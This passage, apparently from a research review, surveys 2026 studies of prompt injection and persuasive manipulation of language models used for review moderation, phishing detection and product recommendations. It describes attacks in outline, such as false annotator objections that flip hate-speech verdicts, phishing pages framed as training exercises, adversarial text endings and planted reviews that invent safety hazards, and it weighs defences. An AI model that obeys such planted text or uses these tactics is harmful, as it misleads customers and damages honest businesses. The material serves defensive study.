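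Google published no absolute numbers, so the 32% rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It is also unclear whether the figure includes businesses promoting themselves. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists search manipulation among the malicious uses, but in Google's post only the headings on data theft and destruction include the word "malicious", and promotion has a separate heading. The rise probably has little to do with reviews.

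Google described the attempts it found as unsophisticated but expects them to become more common and more sophisticated. Forcepoint, a security company, published its own findings in the same week. According to Help Net Security, neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint thought identical templates on several sites pointed to organised tools. Many of the companies reporting on this subject sell security products and have an interest in making the threat look large, so their admissions that the attempts were crude are somewhat more credible.

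Injections tend to stay in place. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages where they had found injections in October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. This figure leaves out pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025, so it doesn't measure growth.

### What scans of the web miss

A scan can find injected instructions on a page, but it can't show what a model did with them. Outsiders can test whether an instruction steers a public chatbot's answer by running the chatbot with and without it. They can't do this with a platform's moderation model because they have neither the model nor the rest of its context.

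Scans also cover only part of the web. Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and sites that disallow crawling, so Google's scan excluded most social media, which the company plans to study separately. If a review platform disallows crawling, its reviews are missing from Google's scan and from most of the data that Khodayari and colleagues used. Complaints and appeals are never public, so scans miss them too. A website could also show an instruction only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else.

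Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they confirmed were attempts to replace the model's task outright. The figure is high partly because they searched for phrases that do this. They acknowledge that they may have missed text in other languages, disguised wording, instructions in images and subtler requests. For example, a sentence in a review suggesting that summaries should focus on the hotel's new management would match none of the usual patterns.

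Evidence from hiring suggests that the gap may be large. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company. They used two detectors, neither of which relied on set phrases. One looked for text invisible to readers, such as tiny or white lettering, and used a language model to judge whether the applicant had hidden it on purpose. The other compared an image of each page with the text that software extracted from that page. About 1% of the résumés contained hidden injections, and more than 90% of those contained no instructions, only material such as lists of skills that the applicant wanted the software to count.

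A search for instructions would have missed nearly all of these. The equivalent in a review is a false statement written to influence a model, such as the invented safety hazards that Zendel and colleagues planted. The résumé detectors are also poorly suited to reviews, because they look for hidden text, which a plain review form mostly rules out.

Platforms also remove some attempts before anyone outside can find them, so a scan of published reviews would find only instructions that had got past screening. Trustpilot removed 7.8 million reviews in 2025, and outsiders cannot check whether any of them contained instructions for a model. The large platforms' published removal totals do not appear to list prompt injection separately. On a small scale, injections also disappear from websites. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in visible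 parts of the page's code were gone, some because a listing had expired or somebody had removed the content.

Some hidden instructions were found only because a person noticed something odd in the documents. Search Engine Journal reported that a man suing a medical group in Connecticut filed motions in July 2026 with tiny white text telling AI models to agree with him. The judge noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper and sanctioned him in August. The magazine's timeline of such cases runs from scientific papers and résumés to this court filing but includes no customer reviews. Microsoft names user reviews as a place where instructions might be, but gives no example.

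The lack of a public case is weak evidence that reviews are free of injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one in 124,000 of the Common Crawl pages. At that rate, about 570 of the 70.1 million reviews that Trustpilot received in 2025 would have contained an instruction for a model. Explicit instructions appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 résumés, where applicants know that software may judge them. At that rate, up to 70,000 of the Trustpilot reviews would have contained one. Neither rate comes from reviews, and the real number could lie outside this range. But even 70,000 would be less than 1% of the reviews that Trustpilot removed that year, and the public would not have seen any injected instructions in the removed reviews.

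## Experiments on moderation decisions

Experiments can show how a model's decision changes under attack, which scans of live websites can't. Researchers have run such experiments on hate-speech posts, phishing pages, news articles and industrial documents. None of these are customer reviews, so the results show how moderation models can fail, but not how often they fail on a review platform.

### A false objection to a correct verdict

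In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most resembles a false complaint about an honest review. A language model first judged whether a social-media post was hateful or normal. It then received its verdict back with an objection, which the prompt attributed to a trained human annotator, and judged the post again. The objection always supported the wrong label. The setup is realistic in one respect, since *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes language models working alongside human moderators.

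The posts came from two English-language datasets. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has 44,671 posts involving stereotypes and social bias. The Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) has 19,133, many of them hostile only in context. Lu and colleagues wrote four kinds of objection:

- a bare statement that the annotator had chosen the other label
- a changed rule, which made the definition of hate speech narrower or broader to suit the attacker
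- a specific reason, such as reading a hateful post as a joke or a harmless one as coded abuse
- a changed rule and a specific reason together

The table gives the share of SBIC posts that each model judged correctly, with hateful and normal posts counting equally.

| Model | No objection | Bare disagreement | Changed rule | Specific reason | Rule and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 72.2% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
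| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 43.7% | 60.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.6% | 41.8% | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 67.3% | 47.0% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% | 24.2% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 4.2% |

The most damaging objection cut accuracy from 83.9% to 63.4% for GPT-5.1, from 84.8% to 43.7% for Gemini 2.5, and from 75.9% to 22.3% for Qwen3-8B. Random guessing between two labels would be right half the time, so Qwen3-8B's 22.3% means it mostly adopted the annotator's label.

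A model's accuracy without objections does little to predict how well it will resist them. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 started out almost equal in accuracy and ended 20 points apart. In a separate test of three sizes of Qwen3.5, the largest was the most accurate at first (78.8%) and the least accurate after the combined objection (19.6%). The smallest was still 42.6% accurate after that objection, but mainly because it labeled nearly everything hateful.

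Deferring to an annotator can make a model more accurate. When Lu and colleagues reversed the test and had the annotator argue for the correct label, the combined objection raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.9% to 97.3%. A platform that trained its model to ignore objections would lose such corrections. Because some objections are correct, an auditor also can't treat a verdict reversed after an objection as a sign of tampering.

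### Condemning harmless posts and excusing hateful ones

False objections led most models to condemn harmless posts (smearing) more often than to excuse hateful ones (whitewashing). The next table shows how many harmless and hateful SBIC posts each model judged correctly before and after the objection that most reduced its overall accuracy.

| Model | Harmless posts | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
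| GPT-5.1 | 90.1% → 70.6% | 77.7% → 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 80.2% → 33.6% | 89.3% → 53.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 88.7% → 41.2% | 82.5% → 34.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 91.5% → 30.3% | 65.0% → 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 6.4% | 85.2% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9% → 7.5% | 75.1% → 0.8% |

Gemma4-E4B shows the pattern most clearly. It hardly changed its verdicts on hateful posts but judged most of the harmless ones hateful. GPT-5.1 lost about as much accuracy on harmless posts as on hateful ones here, but on IHC the combined objection cut its accuracy from 76.8% to 44.9% on harmless posts and only from 75.7% to 60.5% on hateful ones. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, since after a bare disagreement it still judged 35.5% of harmless posts correctly but only 12.8% of hateful ones. For Claude 4.5, which type of post it misjudged more often depended on the objection.

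Some of the asymmetry may come from the wording of the changed rules. The smearing rule is so broad that a model applying it correctly would condemn some posts the dataset labels normal. But the asymmetry also appears when the objection contains no rule. After a simple disagreement, Gemini 2.5's accuracy on SBIC fell from 80.2% to 47.2% on harmless posts and only from 89.3% to 82.2% on hateful ones.

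A business that files a false complaint about an honest review is trying to cause this error. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.1 would condemn 29 of 100 harmless posts if someone falsely objected to each one, compared with 10 if nobody objected. Gemini 2.5 would condemn 66 instead of 20.

Lu and colleagues suggest that hateful posts often contain clear signals, while making a harmless post look hateful relies on weak or ambiguous cues. Honest criticism may be vulnerable for a similar reason. An angry restaurant review contains nothing that proves its author ate there, and a complaint about the review can present its anger as abuse or its detail as inside knowledge.

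The direction of error depends on the model and the task. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested a different kind of judge, which decides whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. All of its confident mistakes were harmful answers that it passed, 30 out of 267. Adding an opinion, a claim of authority or a claim of safety to a harmful answer rarely changed the verdict. A platform would therefore have to test its own model for both wrongly passed and wrongly blocked content.

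### Lost confidence, second looks and defences

Objections sometimes made a model less sure of a verdict without changing it. Lu and colleagues tracked the probability that Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B gave to the correct label. On SBIC, smearing reversed 57.0% of their correct verdicts on harmless posts, and in another 4.8% it shifted the probability by more than 0.15 without changing the verdict. Whitewashing reversed 20.5% and shifted another 5.2%. Shifts without a reversal were much more common in Llama-3.1-8B, where a bare disagreement reversed 49.0% of correct verdicts on harmless posts and shifted a further 26.0%. If a platform publishes reviews automatically only when its model is confident, a loss of confidence could delay an honest review that the model still considers acceptable.

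When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to explain its final verdicts, its explanations usually acknowledged the changed verdict after the combined objection (60.5% of cases on SBIC). But after a changed rule, 33.9% of its explanations on IHC cited evidence in the post without mentioning any change. A staff member who read only such an explanation would have no reason to suspect that an objection had influenced the verdict.

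Asking the models to reconsider, without arguing for either label, did not restore their first verdicts. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 9% to 14%, while Qwen3-8B's, which was already low, changed by at most 5.5%. The false objection probably kept its influence because it was still in the context. A new objection of a different kind lowered accuracy more, by a further 18.3% for GPT-5.1 and 30.2% for Qwen3-8B on average.

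The researchers then tried three defences against the combined objection. One put an opposing annotator's opinion, in support of the model's first verdict, ahead of the false one. The other two were follow-up instructions, either to ignore any instructions inside the objection or to set the annotator's opinion aside and judge the text alone. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on SBIC:

| Condition | Harmless posts judged correctly | Hateful posts judged correctly |
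|---|---|---|
| No objection | 66.6% | 85.2% |
| Combined objection, no defence | 6.4% | 38.1% |
| Opposing opinion added | 7.6% | 99.8% |
| Told to ignore instructions in the objection | 21.1% | 35.4% |
| Told to judge the text alone | 47.0% | 41.6% |

The opposing opinion gave the best overall accuracy, but only because it led the model to label almost everything hateful, so it would barely have helped an honest review. Telling the model to judge the text alone helped harmless posts most, though the model still labelled more than half of them hateful. Telling it to ignore embedded instructions helped less, perhaps because a false objection persuades mainly through its claims. Gemma4-E4B gained less than three percentage points of accuracy from either instruction, and the opposing opinion made it worse on harmless posts.

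Training worked much better. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on examples of this second-judgment task. Under the combined objection, Llama-3.1-8B then kept 86.2% accuracy on SBIC, compared with 4.2% before training. The remaining losses were mostly on harmless posts. The published test of these models covers only the combined objection, so it is unclear how they would handle a new kind of false objection, or a true one.

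These results apply only partly to review platforms. Whether a post is hateful is often open to interpretation, while many disputes about reviews are about facts, such as whether the writer was ever a customer. The false text was presented as feedback from a supposedly neutral expert, not hidden in the post. A complaint from the business under review should influence a model less, provided the platform tells it who wrote the complaint. The models also had to answer in one word, and companies have since released stronger versions of the largest ones.

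### Text that instructs its own classifier

A fake review with an injected instruction is a different problem because the text being judged contains the attack. Researchers have studied this in scientific peer review and in phishing detection, where the person who controls the page gains most from a wrong verdict.

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands. They combined 25 messages to the model with eight positions on each page to make 2,000 test pages. Without the messages, all four models they tested recognised every page as phishing. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

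| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | With the researchers' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

Koide and colleagues counted any result other than "phishing" as a successful attack, including refusals and unusable output, so the models were persuaded less often than these figures suggest. On a review platform, a refusal would help an attacker only if the software published reviews its model had failed to judge.

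The most effective messages described the page as something harmless, such as a security training exercise. With the short prompt, they succeeded on 58.3% of GPT-5's pages and 97.3% of Grok 4 Fast's. The notes Cloudflare found in customers' code used the same kind of claim.

Injections generally worked better in hidden parts of the page than in visible ones. In a smaller test that is more relevant to reviews, Koide and colleagues put a short message only in the page's web address, where there is little room and no way to hide text. With the short prompt, the message fooled Grok 4 Fast on 33.5% of pages, Llama 4 Maverick on 22.0%, GPT-5 on 20.0% and Gemma 3 27B on none.

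The defence marked the page's content as untrusted, gave the model a list of the brands' genuine addresses and checked the format of its answer. It reduced successful attacks on every model, but it also made Gemma 3 27B flag 25.2% of 250 ordinary websites as phishing, up from 6.5% with the short prompt. For a review platform, the equivalent would be a defence against fake reviews that also increases the number of honest reviews removed.

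Models that classify other kinds of documents are also vulnerable to injected instructions. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attacks using injected text in industrial documents succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. The rate was 64.0% for classifying chemical hazards and 59.0% for classifying goods for customs.

### Stock phrases and tailored text

A newer type of language model, the *typed decision model*, seems well suited to screening reviews. It answers a fixed question with a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. The best known, TypeSafe's Jev, takes about 0.3 seconds and costs about four cents per million input tokens. If a review and the platform's rules came to 500 tokens, Jev could judge all 70.1 million reviews that Trustpilot received in 2025 for about $1,400. It is not public whether any review platform uses such a model.

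Jev resists crude attacks well. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, tried common injection phrases, including demands for a particular answer, and none changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) found that injected text in 510 cases shifted Jev's probabilities but rarely made it choose the attacker's option. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports a 1.8% success rate for one injected sentence in that work.

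The results change when attackers can try many versions and see how the model responds. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used another language model to write and refine attacks on 862 questions from eight fields, including moderation. They attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly and discarded any edit that changed the right answer.

| Text added to the content | Correct answers reversed |
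|---|---|
| Command to ignore the task and return a chosen answer | 92.0% |
| Notice posing as a message from an administrator | 86.1% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |
| Somebody else's stated wish or belief | 57.5% |

Repeating the same question without an attack produced a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. In a sample that included weaker methods, such as swapping synonyms, the first version of an attack worked in 13.1% of cases and the full search in 43.2%, so most successful attacks required trying more than one version.

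Flawed arguments worked nearly as well as commands, much like the invented safety hazards that Zendel and colleagues planted in travel reviews. Hu and colleagues also tried an argument on a working filter that screens requests to a chatbot. The argument lowered the risk score of a forbidden request from 2.5 to 1.8, below the blocking threshold of 2, and the request got through in all three trials.

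Somebody trying to get a fake review published could not easily run such a search on the platform itself, because the platform doesn't reveal its model's probabilities and hundreds of nearly identical submissions would attract attention. The successful arguments and commands needed a median of 24 attempts, which a broker with several accounts could manage. But the broker would see only whether each review appeared, and so would learn much less from each attempt than the researchers did.

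If a platform used a model that anyone can buy access to, a broker might also develop adversarial text privately and submit it only once. Liu and colleagues used automated word changes to find short endings that reversed Jev's answers when added to a document. They developed one ending for each of 12 datasets, using ten documents each time, and these endings reversed 43% of answers on other documents. An ending found on scientific papers also reversed 90% to 100% of answers in five other tasks, including sorting news and patents, without further searching. Nobody has shown this attack on a review platform, and the platform's other checks on accounts and devices would still apply.

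### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Sending doubtful reviews to a human investigator, as Amazon does, protects against steered decisions only if steering makes the model doubtful.

In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models sort news articles into four topics. They added a note to each article falsely stating that editors had already confirmed a different topic. Three commercially hosted models chose the false topic for 60%, 27% and 21% of the articles. When the note also described the label as certain, the rates rose to 99–100%. The prompts did not warn the models about instructions in the articles, so a platform that includes such a warning might see lower rates.

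The models were usually less confident in the false topic than in their normal answers, but this didn't help much in detecting steered answers. Yao and colleagues set an alarm for low-confidence answers that would flag no more than about 5% of untouched articles. Because some of those articles were ambiguous, the alarm could flag only answers with a probability below roughly 0.62 to 0.70, so a steered answer with a probability of 0.80 passed as normal. The alarm missed 51% to 70% of the answers steered by the simple note, and 99% to 100% of those steered by the note that claimed certainty.

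Checking with a second model didn't solve the problem, because it read the same note. When the note was worded with certainty, a second model chose the same false topic in 99% to 100% of the cases where the first had been fooled.

Hu and colleagues found that attacks can also create work for staff. They assumed a service that acts on Jev's answers when Jev's confidence is at least 0.8 and sends the rest to staff. Under attack, 41.3% of the answers the service would otherwise have handled automatically went to staff, and 23.5% of those it still handled automatically were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the error rate to 7.9%, but the service then handled only 37.7% of answers automatically. A platform with tens of millions of reviews a year would struggle to find enough staff to check the rest.

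## Experiments with planted reviews and AI recommendations

When a customer asks an AI assistant to suggest a tour operator, the assistant chooses one based on other people's reviews. Someone can try to change that choice by planting text among the reviews, without getting any review removed. Two experiments from 2026 showed that planted reviews can change the choice even when they contain no instructions, and that an instruction can backfire. The experiments also help explain when each effect occurs and what might prevent it.

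### An invented safety hazard

Zendel and colleagues wrote planted reviews that looked like ordinary travellers' accounts. Each described a safety hazard at a legitimate provider, such as a lapsed certification, and recommended a fictional competitor called LocalGems. None of the text addressed the model.

The researchers sent their 500 requests about ten kinds of travel service to six models from Google, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. The attacker had again written a quarter of the reviews on each page. An attack succeeded if the model named LocalGems as its main or only recommendation. Zendel and colleagues also tried the same number of other kinds of review, in the same positions, to find out which part of the planted text mattered.

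| Planted reviews | LocalGems recommended |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | 66.0% |
| Invented safety hazard at other providers | 60.4% |
| Complaint of unethical conduct by other providers | 8.2% |
| Praise for LocalGems, with no complaint | 6.8% |
| None | 0.7% |

The first three figures come from four of the six models, and the last two from three of those four.

The most informative comparison is with the complaint of unethical conduct, which accused the same providers but did hardly better than plain praise, a difference that could be chance. The safety hazard did better than this complaint on all ten services and all four models. An accusation alone is therefore not enough, and the models seem to give special weight to reports of danger.

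The researchers used a second language model to grade the answers and to judge how each model had reached its choice. In successful hazard attacks, the models usually ruled out the legitimate providers (97% to 99% of successes on four models, 70% to 75% on the other two). This part of the evidence is weaker because a person who checked 100 answers agreed with the grader 90% of the time on whether the attack had succeeded, but only moderately on how the model had reached its choice.

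Two more kinds of planted review contained no instruction. One included a made-up endorsement from an official body. In the other, the reviewer compared the providers and found concrete advantages in LocalGems.

| Model | Writer's comparison | Official endorsement | Safety hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 73.5% | 90.7% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% | 78.9% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 85.5% | 76.3% | 74.9% |
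| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 75.3% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.6% | 68.1% | 53.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3% | 4.0% | 22.5% |

On five of the six models, an endorsement or a comparison succeeded more often than the hazard. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model, was more susceptible to the hazard. Zendel and colleagues think this suggests that training a model to avoid harm creates the weakness, though they did not test models at different stages of training. On the three models that received both, the writer's specific comparison succeeded about 52% of the time and general praise 6.8%.

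The attack can work even when planted reviews make up much less than a quarter of the page. Zendel and colleagues extended the page about jeep tours to 120 reviews and varied the number of planted ones. The attack succeeded in 74% of 50 answers with four planted reviews and in 78% with 32. Almost all the variation came from Grok 4.3, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose LocalGems more than 90% of the time however few planted reviews there were. Fake upvotes made little difference. Planted reviews worked best at the top of the page and worst in the middle, where their success rate fell by up to 9.8 percentage points.

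Most of these reviews also got past software that screens for injected instructions. ProtectAI's detector flagged none, and Lakera Guard, a commercial service, flagged 22% of them, as well as 8% of genuine reviews. Zendel and colleagues estimated how often each attack would work behind a detector by multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of planted reviews that the detector let through.

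| Detector | Safety hazard | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| ProtectAI | 60.4% | 35.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 47.1% | 10.6% |

The multiplication assumes that blocking a fifth of the planted reviews removes a fifth of the successes. If four reviews work nearly as well as 32, a detector that misses most of the planted reviews may hardly reduce success, so 47.1% is probably too low. The estimates for instructions may be too low for the same reason.

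### Browsers and search

To test whether the attack works on finished products, Zendel and colleagues posted a page of reviews of fictitious operators on their own website. They then asked four AI browsing tools for a recommendation, 20 times for each kind of attack.

| Product | Chose the attacker's listing, safety hazard | Chose it, instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
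| Brave's assistant | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Perplexity's Comet | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The results for Edge and Comet are hard to explain by chance, but the difference for Codex could be luck. Brave's assistant chose the listing every time under both attacks. Zendel and colleagues report no browser trials on a clean page, so Brave's result may be weak evidence of either attack's effect.

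To test assistants that search first, the researchers put two pages with planted reviews into a collection of nine or ten. A search tool then chose one, three or five pages for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to read. When given the original page directly, this model had chosen LocalGems in 98% of cases.

| Search method | Pages returned | Searches that returned a planted page | LocalGems recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
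| Matching keywords | 1 | 59% | 30% |
| Matching keywords | 3 | 89% | 57% |
| Matching keywords | 5 | 98% | 50% |
| Matching meaning | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Matching meaning | 3 | 5% | 1% |
| Matching meaning | 5 | 70% | 31% |

Most of the difference in attack success comes from how often the search returned a planted page. Once a planted page reached the model, the attack succeeded in roughly half to two thirds of cases, wherever there were enough cases to measure. Clean pages in the results seem to have helped the model resist the attack, which may be why keyword search was slightly safer with five results than with three.

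These rates come from the most susceptible model and a collection in which a fifth of the pages were tainted. A large platform has far more clean text to search. But an attacker can write reviews that the search method is likely to pick. Tripadvisor's Ollie, for example, favours detailed and recent reviews, and a fake review can easily be both.

### A rule requiring independent support

Zendel and colleagues also tested a defence that only added text to the model's instructions. The text told the model to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts behind it were very similar in wording, timing or structure. The model was allowed to mention such a claim, but not to rule out a provider because of it without support from independent sources.

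The researchers tested the rule with three models on three of the services, for 450 answers in all. The hazard attack's overall success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. By model, it fell from 64.7% to 0.7% on Grok 4.3, from 52.7% to 1.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 88.0% to 8.7% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models still mentioned the hazard in 98.4% of cases, at least in their reasoning, but they ruled out a legitimate provider in only 4.0%, down from 90.9%.

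The attacker in this test did not adapt to the rule. Someone who knew the rule could spread the same story over more accounts and vary the wording. The researchers did not test this. The rule also applies only to safety claims, so an invented endorsement or a flattering comparison would not trigger it, although these worked better than the hazard claim on most of the models.

A platform that used this rule to stop fake warnings could also suppress real ones. If only one guest had reported food poisoning at a hotel, an assistant would have to treat the report as unverified and keep recommending the hotel on its other merits. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine warning from a single source would have to wait, but they did not measure how often this would happen.

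A more general request for caution can backfire. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, gave 12 models search results for 225 products. They had replaced the leading brand's name with an invented one in the top three of ten pages and left the rest of the text unchanged. The models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. When Luo and Chen told the models to be wary of unfamiliar brands and give weight to agreement between sources, the average rate rose by 10.5 percentage points, and the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by 44.

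Luo and Chen think the warning made the models examine an invented name they would otherwise have ignored. The planted pages also agreed with one another, so checking for agreement would not have exposed them. Luo and Chen then tried a strict filter that accepted a brand only if it appeared in four of the ten pages. It caught the invented brand in 90% of cases but also rejected 52% to 73% of the legitimate recommendations. It would presumably do the most harm to small businesses that few people have written about.

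### An instruction that backfired

Paeng's experiment used 40 Korean-language reviews and product pages about wireless earbuds from nine brands. Four of them concerned the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a little-known product that two of the models never recommended without these documents. One of the four contained Paeng's instruction to recommend it. Each model then named its top two products, in 100 trials for the two smaller models and 50 for the two larger ones.

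The table shows how often Edifier was in the top two. "Persuasion" means an emotional story, a false claim to expertise, and a claim to be the latest product, with no instruction. For the last column, Paeng combined the persuasion with the instruction, added a sensational opening, and tripled the document's length.

| Model | Unchanged documents | Persuasion only | Instruction only | Everything combined |
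|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of recommending Edifier, and the rates of three newer OpenAI models rose when Paeng also lengthened the document. The instruction lowered the rates of the two larger Claude models. This drop was specific to instructions, since persuasion alone raised Sonnet's rate from 26% to 70%. Opus's rate also rose with persuasion alone, though by an amount that could be chance. When Paeng combined all the techniques, Opus never recommended Edifier in 50 trials, although the other three documents about the brand were clean.

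This could mean that Opus just ignored the altered document. To check, Paeng replaced it with a review of another company's earbuds and kept the three clean Edifier documents. Opus then recommended Edifier in 28% of trials. If Opus had only ignored the altered document, the rate should have stayed near 28% when it was present. Instead, the rate fell to 0% with everything combined and to 8% with the instruction alone. The tampering therefore seems to have counted against the clean documents too, and the brand would have been better off without the altered page.

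The evidence for Sonnet is weaker. Its rate was 8% both when Paeng removed the document and when the document contained only the instruction, as one would expect if Sonnet had ignored only that document.

Paeng suggests that Opus lowers its trust in a whole brand after finding an instruction that promotes the brand. The effect did not extend to every brand in the collection. When Paeng put the instruction and the other changes into a document about Apple's AirPods, Edifier's rate on Opus went from 54% to 46%, which could be chance. But the experiment can't show whether the model tracks brands or reacts to words the documents share.

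Better-known brands seem less vulnerable. With everything combined, Opus's rate fell from 76% to 42% for AirPods and from 34% to 20% for Samsung's Galaxy Buds, though the Galaxy Buds drop could be chance. There were eight documents about AirPods and seven about Galaxy Buds, compared with four about Edifier. The additional clean documents may have offered some protection, but the brands' fame could also explain the difference.

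### How a rival could exploit this

If an assistant reacts as Opus did, a business could harm a competitor by planting an enthusiastic review of it that ends with a crude instruction to recommend it. Anyone who finds the instruction will probably blame the competitor. Customers' reviews of one business are also much like Paeng's four documents about one brand, since they come from different writers and a model reads them together.

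Deleting a tampered document doesn't fully solve the problem. In Paeng's experiment, deletion cut the brand's rate from 54% to 28%, because the document was a favourable review that the model had relied on. An attacker who can add text to a competitor's best review, for example in a comment below it, therefore gains whether the platform deletes the page or leaves it up. Removing only the instruction would presumably restore the 54% rate, but the platform would have to find exactly where the planted text begins and ends.

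Warning the models or giving them criteria helped only partly. Without either, Opus recommended Edifier in 8% of trials after the instruction. Telling Opus to ignore injected instructions raised this to 20%. Telling it to base its choice on noise cancelling, battery life and other specifications, without mentioning instructions, raised it to 36%, still well short of 54%. For Sonnet, the warning made no measurable difference, and the criteria raised the rate from 8% to 22%. Criteria for judging helped more than warnings about what to ignore, as with the false objections to hate-speech verdicts.

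On GPT-5.4, the trick would greatly help the competitor it was meant to hurt. The instruction and the longer text together raised Edifier's rate from 24% to 82%. Where the trick works as intended, the victim would find it hard to notice, because Opus never refused to answer and just put other brands in the top two places.

### Newer models and untested conditions

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment directly. Both used models available in the first half of 2026, some of which newer versions have since replaced. Zendel and colleagues tested mostly small or inexpensive models, and Paeng covered one language and one kind of product. Neither experiment shows how a platform's own assistant would behave with its own instructions and way of selecting reviews.

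The closest later test included Claude Sonnet 5, a successor to one of the models Paeng tested. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) saved live web pages for four requests about restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours. They had a language model edit one page up to 20 times, stopping when a chosen business came first in the answer. This worked in 62 of 124 attempts. With the pages unchanged, the chosen business never came first in 160 runs.

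Plain claims that a business was the best worked much better than instructions to rank it first. Caville and colleagues measured how far the business rose, from 0 for no movement to 1 for the largest possible gain. Claims in the visible text averaged 0.92 on Sonnet 5 and 1.00 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while instructions in the same place averaged 0.04 and 0.38. Sonnet 5 sometimes pointed out the instruction and named the page it came from, but did not reliably do this with false claims. Each average comes from only six attempts.

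In one case, Sonnet 5 ignored general boasts about a tour operator but ranked it second after the attacker added an invented rating with a precise number of reviews. Sonnet 5 still attributed those figures to the company. When it later ranked the operator first, it stated the invented ranking as fact. A customer reading that answer could not have known that the only source was the operator's own website.

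Caville and colleagues' results can't show whether newer Claude models still penalise a brand as Opus 4.6 did. In every test on Sonnet 5, the chosen business was not on the list at the start, so it had no position to lose. A direct test would need a business that the model already recommends, with an instruction in one of several documents about it.

How well these results apply to real businesses probably depends on how much information the model has about their competitors. LocalGems had no reputation, which might make a model more likely to discount its reviews, or might leave the model with less information that contradicts them. Luo and Chen found that an invented brand misled models in 22.8% of cases for phones and computers but in 81.7% for restaurants. They attribute the difference to how much information the models already had about the brands. If they are right, local businesses,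 which depend heavily on reviews, are the most vulnerable to this manipulation.

None of these experiments tested whether an attacker could suppress honest criticism. Zendel and colleagues had the attacker discredit good providers, and Paeng and Caville's team measured how often a model recommended a product or business. It is unclear whether a planted endorsement can make a model overlook several genuine reports of food poisoning. Models gave weight to a hazard, which suggests that this would be harder than outranking a competitor with good reviews.

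### Whether "injected instruction" is too narrow a name

Zendel and colleagues' hazard attack needs no instruction, while the effect Paeng found depends on the model recognising one. A platform that treated instructions and persuasive claims alike might miss that a model can react to them in opposite ways.

The term "injected instructions" is arguably too narrow, because attackers want to change the model's decision and will use any text that does so. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, asked models to pick the best of several products and added text to one of the inferior options. The table shows how often the models still chose the best product.

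| Model | Instruction to choose the inferior product | False claim that it is popular |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% → 40.5% | 86.5% → 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.5% → 97.0% | 84.0% → 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% → 77.5% | 86.0% → 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% → 88.0% | 89.5% → 71.0% |

The older Gemini model was more vulnerable to the instruction. The newer one, Gemini 3 Pro, resisted it completely but lost almost 30 points when shown the false claim of popularity. A platform that tested only instructions would have concluded that it was safe.

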